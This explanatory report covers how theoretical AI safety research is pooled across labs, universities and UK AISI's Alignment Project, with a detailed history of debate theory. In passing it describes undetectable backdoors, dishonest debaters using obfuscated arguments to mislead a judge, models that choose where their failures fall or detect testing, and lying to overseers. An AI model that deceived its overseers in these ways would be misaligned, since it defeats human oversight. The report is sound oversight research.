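# Organisational structures for pooling theoretical AI safety research across universities and industry labs

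## What is theoretical AI safety research, and what does it mean to pool it?

Theoretical artificial intelligence (AI) safety research seeks proofs, mathematical models or principled arguments about when AI systems behave safely, rather than testing particular models. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, even in situations nobody tested. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, uses a slightly wider definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, where an aligned system also avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight and control.

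Few people can do this work, and they are spread across universities, government institutes, nonprofits and industry labs. Industry labs are the companies, or research divisions of companies, that build the most capable AI models. Pooling means combining money, staff, computing power or results from several of these organisations for research that none of them fully controls. A joint body is any organisation or programme through which pooling happens.

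### What a test covers and what a theorem covers

Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that changes those numbers in millions of small steps until the outputs score well on a large body of examples. The examples determine the network's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out that infinitely many functions fit the same examples and can differ on all other inputs.

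One response is to test the finished model. Testing can expose real failures without any assumptions about what caused them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. Evaluators who see no failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than about once in a thousand times, but only on inputs that resemble the trials. The claim does not cover kinds of request that no evaluator thought of, or the behaviour of a model that can tell a trial from ordinary use. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, points out that testing finds failures but cannot establish that important classes of problem are absent. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that its measurements of alignment focused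 on relatively surface-level properties, which sufficed for the chatbots of the day.

Theorists can sometimes prove that testing must fail. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular trigger input. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and one of RESI's founders, showed with colleagues how to insert a backdoor that no practical method can detect, provided that a mathematical problem called learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. Under that assumption, no practical test can find every backdoor in every network. The construction needs a network with a special algebraic structure, so the result does not show that backdoors in today's commercial models are undetectable. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists a less restrictive version as an open problem.

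A theorem about a training method applies to every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet. Researchers usually aim to prove an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory that started in 2026, defines this as an assurance that a training protocol converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour once quantities such as training time and amount of data are large enough. Roughly, for any tolerated error rate ε, there is some amount of training N beyond which the system behaves unsafely in at most a fraction ε of cases.

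The difficulty lies in meeting the conditions. Resolution acknowledges that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms (methods that learn from trial and reward) but not for neural networks, and it does not aim to prove them for neural networks. It plans to prove them under assumptions about the training process and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Many proofs also describe an equilibrium, a state in which no participant gains by changing its behaviour, and UK AISI notes that the safety property then holds only if training gets close enough to that state. N may also turn out to be far too large to be practical.

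Even with a valid guarantee, a system can still fail on a share ε of cases. If ε is one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions can get a thousand wrong. Standard learning theory treats those errors as random draws. The alignment team at UK AISI warns that the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls which cases fail, because it could place the failures where they do the most damage. The team expects a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, to combine guarantees with other evidence.

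A proof also depends on somebody having written down the right goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes this dependence explicit. It starts from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard framework in which a learner sees sampled examples and must, with high probability, reach a low error on new examples of the same kind. The paper replaces the single measure of error with a family of proxies for the intended objective. Each proxy has its own loss function (a numerical score for mistakes), examples and threshold for acceptable loss. The problem is then to determine how many proxies a learner must see before it performs well on the rest. The quality of the answer depends on the family of proxies, which people still have to specify.

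### The main areas of theory

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals for alignment research: to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. Theorists approach these goals from six main directions, which overlap.

- In scalable oversight, researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly, such as debate between two AI systems before a human judge, and use complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem needs, to find out when such supervision can work.
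- In learning theory, researchers study how data and training procedures shape what a network learns and how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.
- In game theory, researchers model people and AI systems as players with different aims and look for rules under which safe or honest behaviour is the best strategy.
- In cryptography, together with information theory, researchers prove limits on what an AI system can hide and what a monitor can verify.
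- In work on heuristic arguments, researchers try to make informal reasoning about a system, such as an estimate of how often a rare failure occurs, precise enough for a machine to check.
- In agent foundations, researchers ask what it means for any agent, human or artificial, to have goals and beliefs and to act on them.

Much of this work adapts mathematics from other fields, and the fit is often imperfect. The economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that when an employer does not know which actions a worker has available, the best contract pays the worker in proportion to output. The proof assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, for instance through sabotage. That assumption is in doubt when the worker is an AI system, and UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists the problem without it as a research question. Progress also varies by topic. The 2026 survey *AI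 Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* finds stronger formal guarantees in work on learning people's preferences than in many studies of social interaction or long-term change.

Some researchers doubt that theory can get far by itself. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues from intellectual history that most fields made little progress without constant new observations. An early statement of method from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, describes nearly the opposite approach. Its researchers rejected any algorithm for which they could think of a plausible story of failure, so they could discard most candidates on paper. ARC acknowledged that this method may miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The dispute has since narrowed because there are now capable systems to experiment on. CoRe Safe AI, a centre for conceptual safety research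 at Carnegie Mellon University, holds that these experiments should inform theory, but warns that studying only present systems could hide later problems. Theorists who want to run experiments also need models and computing power, and few have either.

### Where the researchers work

A university professor can stay with a problem for years and hand parts of it to doctoral students, and neighbouring departments are full of people with relevant tools. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT, for example, now apply the theory of incentives to AI systems with a grant from the Alignment Project, a fund that UK AISI runs. The drawback is that universities work more slowly. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* contrasts theory at "academic speed" with the work of AI developers, who have tighter feedback loops and more resources.

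Industry labs have frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and the computing power to experiment on them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* concedes that labs have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of research, and that theoretical ideas may not fit any one organisation's roadmap.

Government institutes can bring rival companies together. UK AISI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the Alignment Project's backers, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies.

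Nonprofits have the most freedom to choose what they study, since they have no product to ship and no courses to teach. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, has said that it chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. The insulation is only partial, because two governments are funding its next phase, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

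People move between these places, sometimes quickly. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced that he would join OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that he thought the best place for him to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab. By September he had instead co-founded a nonprofit, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will still work with OpenAI and other labs, according to Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

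### The case for pooling and the case against it

The simplest argument for pooling is that experienced researchers are scarce. Resolution's founders say too few researchers have enough experience to start new teams, and they want to bring together the small number of people best placed to do the work.

Ideas also cross between areas. Complexity theorists might prove that honest answers are an equilibrium of some oversight method, but the proof is of little use if training never reaches that equilibrium in practice, and whether it does is a question for learning theorists. Researchers on heuristic arguments proposed the computational no-coincidence conjecture, a precise form of the idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics must have a reason. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* presents the conjecture to complexity theorists as an open problem. Resolution's founders add that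 how often groups exchange ideas matters. Groups that share ideas every six months get six exchanges in three years, which is about how long the founders think it may take for superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, to arrive.

There is also an economic argument for pooling. A theorem about a training method does not depend on one company's model, so any lab can use it after publication, and the proof costs the same however many labs use it. Each lab therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay, and a joint body can spread the cost among them. It can also spread the cost of the security that Resolution expects labs to demand before they share their newest models with outsiders.

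One objection to pooling is that theory has traditionally needed little equipment, whereas physicists share an accelerator because none of them could build one alone. This objection has weakened over the past few years as AI systems have begun to do part of the mathematics. In *Import AI 478*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reports that a Resolution researcher used AI agents to translate a known theorem, the resolution of singularities, into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000 in tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's announcement, that is about £100,000, or twice the smallest typical grant from the Alignment Project. This is only one case, the cost is Resolution's own estimate, and plenty of theory still needs no such spending.

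The loss of diversity is a more serious worry. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work. Ten small groups that judge for themselves will probably make different mistakes, while one large group may commit all its people to the same mistake. Resolution's founders accept much of this. They credit small teams with focus, distinct cultures and low coordination costs. They believe that safety research at industry labs has narrowed to too few approaches, and that Resolution could narrow in the same way. They also admit that their hiring may worsen the shortage of experienced people elsewhere.

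This worry is a reason against putting researchers under one management. It applies much less to sharing money, computing power or finished results, because researchers can then stay where they are. There is also little evidence that theorists achieve more in one organisation. Resolution cites the cooperation between UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a research group that studies how networks learn, and observes that no theory nonprofit has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That is a fair criticism of small groups, but it does not show that a large one would do better.

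### Five questions about any joint body

Titles such as "institute", "centre" or "alliance" are a poor guide to how a joint body works. Five questions are more useful.

1. Who employs the researchers? The employer sets salaries and promotions, and decides what happens to people when a project ends.
2. Who pays? A funder that can leave has influence even without a vote.
3. Who chooses the problems? The choice may lie with the researchers, a director, a panel of reviewers or the funders.
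4. Who owns the results? The owner decides who may use code, patents and unpublished findings, and on what terms.
5. Who can delay publication? A sponsor or employer may have the right to a publication embargo, a period during which it can hold back a finished paper, and a joint body may run a dual-use review, a check for results that could help someone cause harm.

Different organisations can hold these powers within one joint body. OpenAI, for instance, put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project and states that its money does not influence which projects are selected.

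Pooling commonly takes three forms. A shared fund collects money from several funders and makes grants to researchers who stay with their own employers. An independent institute employs its own researchers and is not part of a university or company. A member centre is a research centre, usually at a university, whose member companies pay fees and advise or vote on projects. The table shows what is typical of each, but individual contracts vary, especially on ownership and delay.

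| | Shared fund | Independent institute | Member centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the researchers? | Their existing university, company or nonprofit | The institute | Usually the host university |
| Who pays? | Several funders, through one pot | Donors, governments or companies, through grants to the institute | Company members, through fees |
| Who chooses the problems? | The fund sets topics, researchers propose projects, reviewers select | The institute's research leaders | Researchers propose, members advise or vote |
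| Who owns the results? | Usually the researcher's employer, subject to the grant terms | Usually the institute | Usually the university, with rights of use for members |
| Who can delay publication? | The employer, and the fund if the grant terms allow it | The institute | The university, and members for an agreed period |

One organisation can appear in more than one column. LawZero employs its own researchers, as an independent institute does, and also holds a grant from the Alignment Project. A paper funded by that grant may therefore have to satisfy both LawZero's rules and the grant's terms.

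## How does a result in safety theory pass between companies, government and universities?

Researchers can move a result between organisations by publishing papers and changing jobs, without any joint body. For example, people at two AI companies, a government institute and three universities have worked since 2018 on the theory of debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. They have often worked on problems that earlier papers left open.

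### The original proposal

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, addressed a weakness in training with human feedback. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. The paper proposed training two AI systems against each other instead. Both see a question, state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

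"AI Safety via Debate" analyses how much a judge could learn from a debate by replacing the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI system supplies evidence for its answer, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round of argument lets the judge handle problems one level higher in complexity. With polynomially many rounds, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

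In a debate about a long calculation, the judge only has to check one step. Suppose two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, agree on the starting values of a 1,024-step calculation, but Alice claims a result that Bob says is wrong. Alice must now state the values after step 512. If Bob disputes them, the debate moves to the first 512 steps, and if he accepts them, it moves to the last 512. Alice then states the values at the middle of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten halvings, only one step is left. The debaters agree on the values before it and disagree on the values after it, so the judge can settle the dispute by carrying out that step. A calculation of about a million steps would need twenty halvings.

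The theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob needs the correct values at every midpoint, so he has to run the calculation himself. He can do that for 1,024 steps, but no real system could do it for the exponentially long calculations that PSPACE includes. The halving method also works only if each step has a single correct outcome. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results only as analogies. In their one small experiment, two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, whose accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

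### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people took the debaters' places and argued about physics questions. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous phrase and later pick whichever meaning suited the argument, so the researchers let the opponent question a copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. They found no fix for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument for a false conclusion contains only a few errors. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the errors are.

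Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. Bob is in the same position in the 1,024-step example when he knows that Alice's result is wrong but can't tell which half to dispute.

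Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to recognise it. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a subclaim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater has enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

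Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. The researchers mapped two honest arguments, each with around 30 claims and less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side. If an argument depends on 60 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, it holds only about 55% of the time. "There is probably a mistake somewhere" is therefore a fair objection to many true arguments as well as to false ones.

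Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope raised by the PSPACE theorem was too optimistic. If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. They made an exception for large arguments that are robust enough to be correct unless they contain many flaws. That exception later became the theory's central condition.

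### Theorems for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. It modelled human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The best-known theorems on interactive proofs, in which a single powerful prover convinces a weak verifier, do not hold for calculations that consult an oracle. Having two debaters compete avoids this problem.

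Their theorem for the simplest setting covers any calculation that takes T steps and S units of memory. The honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the judge needs time of order S log T. The judge consults a human a constant number of times, however large T is. Roughly, one debater writes out a whole argument, the other checks it and points to a faulty step, and a person judges that step. To help train a model that drafts legal contracts, a rater could then read a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, whatever its length. They also proved a version for human judges whose answers vary at random, and checked the main theorem of that version in Lean.

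The drawback is that Alice has to write out a complete argument that people could check in full, given enough time. For software, she would have to document how and why every part of a program works. Many expert judgements do not come with such an argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returned to debates that explore only one branch of a large argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to say which subclaim is false, and instead gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She earns a reward if she is right. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

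Suppose that one of four subclaims is false and neither debater, Alice or Bob, can tell which. Bob gives each a one in four chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true subclaim, where his estimate is off by only 1/4. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error falls to about 1/16. She therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

The theorem has two parts. First, for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that requires a comparable amount of computation and keeps her average reward close to a level set by how often she answers correctly. Second, an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward if she can answer every subclaim herself and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

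For example, suppose that 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, which is a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If only 46 of the 90 studies found that the drug works, one mistake would overturn it, and ρ would be 46. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because a single false step can ruin them. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, and the paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean instead.

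This result leaves a good deal open:

- The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong.
- The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it builds that strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers. Developers would have to find the strategy through training.
- Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.
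- Human judges may make the same mistake again and again, and the protocol does not correct for that.

The first version also defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen of UC Berkeley and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of UT Austin found the mistake, repaired it by using the separate probability of each subclaim, and joined the paper as authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, thirteen months after the first.

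### Results and objections in 2026

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind then improved the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, Alice answers every subclaim, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the drug example, he would draw one of the 60 favourable studies, and if Alice's conclusion were false, he would have at least a one in four chance of picking a study she had misreported.

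Over d levels of argument, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,100 repetitions would be enough for Bob to catch it with 95% probability. If every claim had 90 subclaims, checking the whole argument would mean judging about 5.9 billion claims at the lowest level.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements to check such an argument. Better debate rules alone cannot lower that number, so further progress would need some assumption about how people judge.

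In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) at MIT doubt that debate is the right approach. It needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which they say may be unrealistic. They use a single prover instead. No such method can work for every calculation that consults a black box, so they look for cases where one can. In the case closest to human oversight, the result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers are wrong, so the verifier can spot-check on the order of 1/ε answers. They also give a protocol that needs only one query, but it requires the black box to have a simple algebraic structure, which suits a database better than a person.

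The MIT method removes the second debater but keeps much the same condition on the argument. Li and colleagues show that, for a single level of argument, this kind of robustness is a special case of their own limit on sensitivity. Both approaches therefore work only for arguments that survive some wrong judgements, as Barnes and Christiano had suspected in 2020. Nobody has yet established how many of the questions that matter for safety have such arguments. Experiments with language models as debaters and judges have given some evidence that debate helps weaker judges, but do not establish this.

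*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) takes an impossibility result about hiding the prover's evidence from those who check the claim and extends it to debate. The extension covers debates in which the honest opponent has limited computing power. This could matter to a company that wants outsiders to verify something about its model without seeing the evidence.

### The safety case at UK AISI

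A government institute needs to know whether results like these could justify using a particular system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, addresses that question. It divides the claim that an AI system is safe in some respect into subclaims. It then has to explain why the subclaims are sufficient and deal with "defeaters", reasons a step might fail. A debate theorem can support the subclaim that training rewards honest answers, but showing that training reached the honest equilibrium requires experiments.

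The paper describes the overall argument as "not strong with current techniques". The exercise was still useful to UK AISI, because the gaps it exposed became the basis for the alignment section of the institute's research agenda.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. The paper argues that alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after it is built. This is a serious objection to approving a system based on a safety case, but a weaker objection to a sketch whose main product was a list of research problems.

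### How the work moved

The table lists where the authors worked and what connected each piece of work to the earlier ones.

| Work | Authors' employers | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | OpenAI | The starting point |
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | OpenAI (Christiano in 2018, Barnes by April 2021) | A paper, and comments from Irving on drafts |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Google DeepMind | A person: Irving, from OpenAI |
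| *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, 2025 | UK AISI (Irving and Pfau) | A person: Irving, from DeepMind |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Google DeepMind and UK AISI; UC Berkeley and UT Austin joined for the corrected version | A continuing collaboration, then an open preprint |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | MIT | Papers, and a requirement that UK AISI's alignment team had published |
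| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | UT Austin, UC Berkeley and Google DeepMind | The collaboration that had corrected the 2025 theorem |

Some researchers changed employers. Beth Barnes was research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist before she worked at OpenAI (Filan 2021). Geoffrey Irving is the most important example. Debate theory seems to have reached both DeepMind and the British government largely because he went to work there. He co-wrote the 2018, 2023 and 2025 papers and the safety-case sketch while working for three different employers, and he has since left government to found Resolution.

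Results also passed between organisations through open publication, which let theorists at two universities find an error in a theorem by authors at a company and a government institute. UK AISI's alignment team publicly set the standard that a proof method must still work when the calculation consults a black box, and the MIT group adopted it. In less formal writing, the Alignment Newsletter's *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, which a DeepMind employee wrote in a personal capacity, summarised the obfuscated arguments problem for readers at other organisations. The newsletter probably did not introduce DeepMind's debate researchers to the problem, because Irving already knew of it.

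Grants played a smaller part. A grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson supported Li, and an AI institute funded by the US National Science Foundation supported Xun. Neither of their papers names a joint body as the organiser of the collaboration or lists UK AISI's Alignment Project as a funder.

Papers and job moves were therefore enough to carry this theory from a company to a government institute and several universities, but the process was slow. Five years passed between the description of obfuscated arguments and the first protocol that dealt with them in recursive debates, and another year before a correct version of the theorem appeared. Part of the mathematics was available much earlier. Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists were publishing on by 2016, two years before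 anyone proposed debate for AI safety. A joint body of complexity theorists and safety researchers in 2020 might have found the connection sooner, and might have had outsiders check the 2025 proof before its release. It could also have arranged tests of the protocols on frontier models.

All of this is a guess about what would have happened, based on a single case. Debate may also be an unusually favourable case. Its theorems contain no information about any company's products, so employers had few reasons to withhold them. Any result that a company kept to itself would be missing from the table.

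An organisation that relies on job moves to gain expertise can also lose it when people leave. UK AISI gained expertise in debate when Irving arrived. When he left for Resolution, Pfau and other members of the institute's alignment team went with him.

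## How does a shared fund for safety theory work?

A shared fund can bring people into safety theory without waiting for them to change jobs. The main example is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025).

### Who puts money in

The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In February 2026, UK AISI announced another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI supplied nearly half of the new money. Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and venture funds also joined.

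These sums are large for alignment research, though small for the AI industry. Open Philanthropy, then the biggest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder.

The Alignment Project is closer to a common selection process with several funders than to a single fund, because its backers do not all pay into one account. Each grant agreement is between the researcher's employer and one or more of the funders. The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes UK AISI, funds a two-year project at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funds Canadian projects through its own programme, according to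 Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta.

Researchers can also receive support other than cash. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists £5 million in AWS cloud computing credits. The fund's website, *The Alignment Project* (AI Security Institute), also mentions credits for sending requests to AI models and advice from the institute's alignment team throughout a project. Commercial companies can apply too, but they may receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the company.

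Seven outside experts advise on the fund's direction. They include Goldwasser, Bengio, the machine learning professor Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. Goldwasser and another adviser, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, have argued for theory in particular. In a statement for UK AISI, Lincoln argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution must withstand "optimization pressure". This means, roughly, that a capable system searching for ways around a safeguard will find weaknesses that ordinary use would not expose.

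### From 800 applications to 60 projects

UK AISI accepted applications for six weeks, until 10 September 2025. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Reviewers judged proposals by the five criteria in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A project had to be relevant to alignment, feasible in the time and budget, and more than a small improvement on existing work. It also had to lead to usable results and have a team that could deliver them. A proposal that failed any criterion could not win a grant.

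The demand for usable results is the hardest for theorists to meet. The guidance calls for tangible outputs and a path to their application, but someone who sets out to prove a guarantee may instead prove that no such guarantee is possible. That proof is useful because others can then stop trying, but no applicant can promise it. To reassure theorists, UK AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, and it counted research papers as acceptable results.

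The reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals, about one in eight. UK AISI then gave each shortlisted team a research sponsor, who spent three or four weeks helping the team improve its plan, its budget and its explanation of why the work would matter. An economist or mathematician new to AI could therefore get advice from a specialist before committing to a project. Sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, so they did not judge proposals they had helped shape.

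Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded, about three in five of the shortlisted teams and at most 7.5% of all applicants. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Without the number of applications from each country, it is hard to tell whether this reflects the reviewers' choices or where the applicants came from.

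UK AISI's staff also influenced the selection through the research agenda, which they wrote before any applications came in. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a version of the agenda on the forum LessWrong, has many questions about scalable oversight and debate. The staff explained that some areas had more detail mainly because they and their collaborators had worked on them, not because those areas were more important. Still, a complexity theorist interested in debate could pick from a long list of problems, while applicants in less developed areas had to formulate more of their own.

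### Theory among the funded projects

Many of the funded projects combine theory with experiments, so the number of theoretical projects depends on how one defines "theoretical". UK AISI, Stanford University and the ELLIS Institute have described six of the projects between them, and two of those are clearly theoretical. The six are not a representative sample, so we cannot use them to estimate the share of theoretical projects among all 60.

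Bergemann and Morris lead one of the two. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They also study "memory design". A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, which allows rules that would be impossible among people, since an employer cannot make a worker forget a conversation. For example, an overseer could ask a system the same question twice and erase its memory in between. A system that lied the first time could not consult its earlier answer to make the second one match. Barnes and Christiano used a similar technique in their debate experiments.

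The other clearly theoretical project is Benjamin Van Roy's at Stanford. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, the project aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. With such a model, theorists could state which features of training cause the problem and then ask which changes would remove it.

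Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, combine theory with experiments to study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's numbers during training. Today's optimisers can reach many possible solutions, and which one they will reach is hard to predict. Silverstein helped develop an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If that still holds for large models, developers could estimate how likely training is to end in one kind of solution rather than another. The grant pays for larger-scale tests, including tests of whether developers can use this predictability to steer training.

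The other three projects are less theoretical or harder to classify. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The ELLIS researchers study whether models can detect that someone is testing them. A third Stanford team, under John Duchi, asks what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences, a question that suits both proofs and experiments.

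It is too early to judge the fund by its results. The government announced the grants in February 2026, and a two-year project that began then will run until 2028.

### What a grant pays for, and on what terms

Grants cover all eligible costs and are usually between £50,000 and £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, a university can add 20% of its labour costs as overheads without further paperwork, which suits theorists because salaries are their main expense. A £450,000 grant could then pay for £375,000 of staff time, or five researchers for a year at £75,000 each.

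The timetable suits them less well. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. It treated these limits flexibly, as the two-year ELLIS grant shows. But even two years is short, given that debate theorists needed five to deal with obfuscated arguments. A grant can support a doctoral student while the project lasts, but not for a whole four-year doctorate.

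Funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones. If a team cannot finish its project, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back, unless the team has good reasons. Theorists can schedule a literature review or a draft but can't predict when they will find a proof, so their milestones need to count partial results and failed attempts. Otherwise, they may promise only theorems they already know how to prove.

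The money also stays with the employer. If a lead researcher moves to another university, the grant agreement ends. This protects the funders, who have run financial checks only on the original employer. But the rule also makes moving harder, and job moves were one of the main ways debate theory spread.

The ownership terms favour the researchers' side. The organisation that receives the grant owns any intellectual property, and the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it. The licence is non-exclusive, so the owner can still license the work to others. It is also sub-licensable, so the Alignment Project can let others use the work, in principle even companies that back the fund. This matters little for theory, because anyone can use a published theorem without a licence, but it matters more for software, such as a tool that checks proofs about neural networks.

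The rules on publication are much less definite. When applicants asked whether the funders had to approve papers, the AI Security Institute answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money. It expected most grants to follow its standard reporting rules, with further limits possible where venture capital was involved. It advised researchers to clarify any requirements with their funder before releasing results. Two teams in the same round could therefore work under different rules, and a theorist would have to read the individual agreement, which is usually not negotiable, to find out who could delay a paper.

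### OpenAI's contribution and the fund's independence

City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* argued at the launch, before OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, that the fund's heavy reliance on corporate partners raised questions about its independence. OpenAI's $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) now makes up about a fifth of the £27 million total. If that total also includes the £5 million in AWS credits, OpenAI and AWS together account for nearly two fifths of it.

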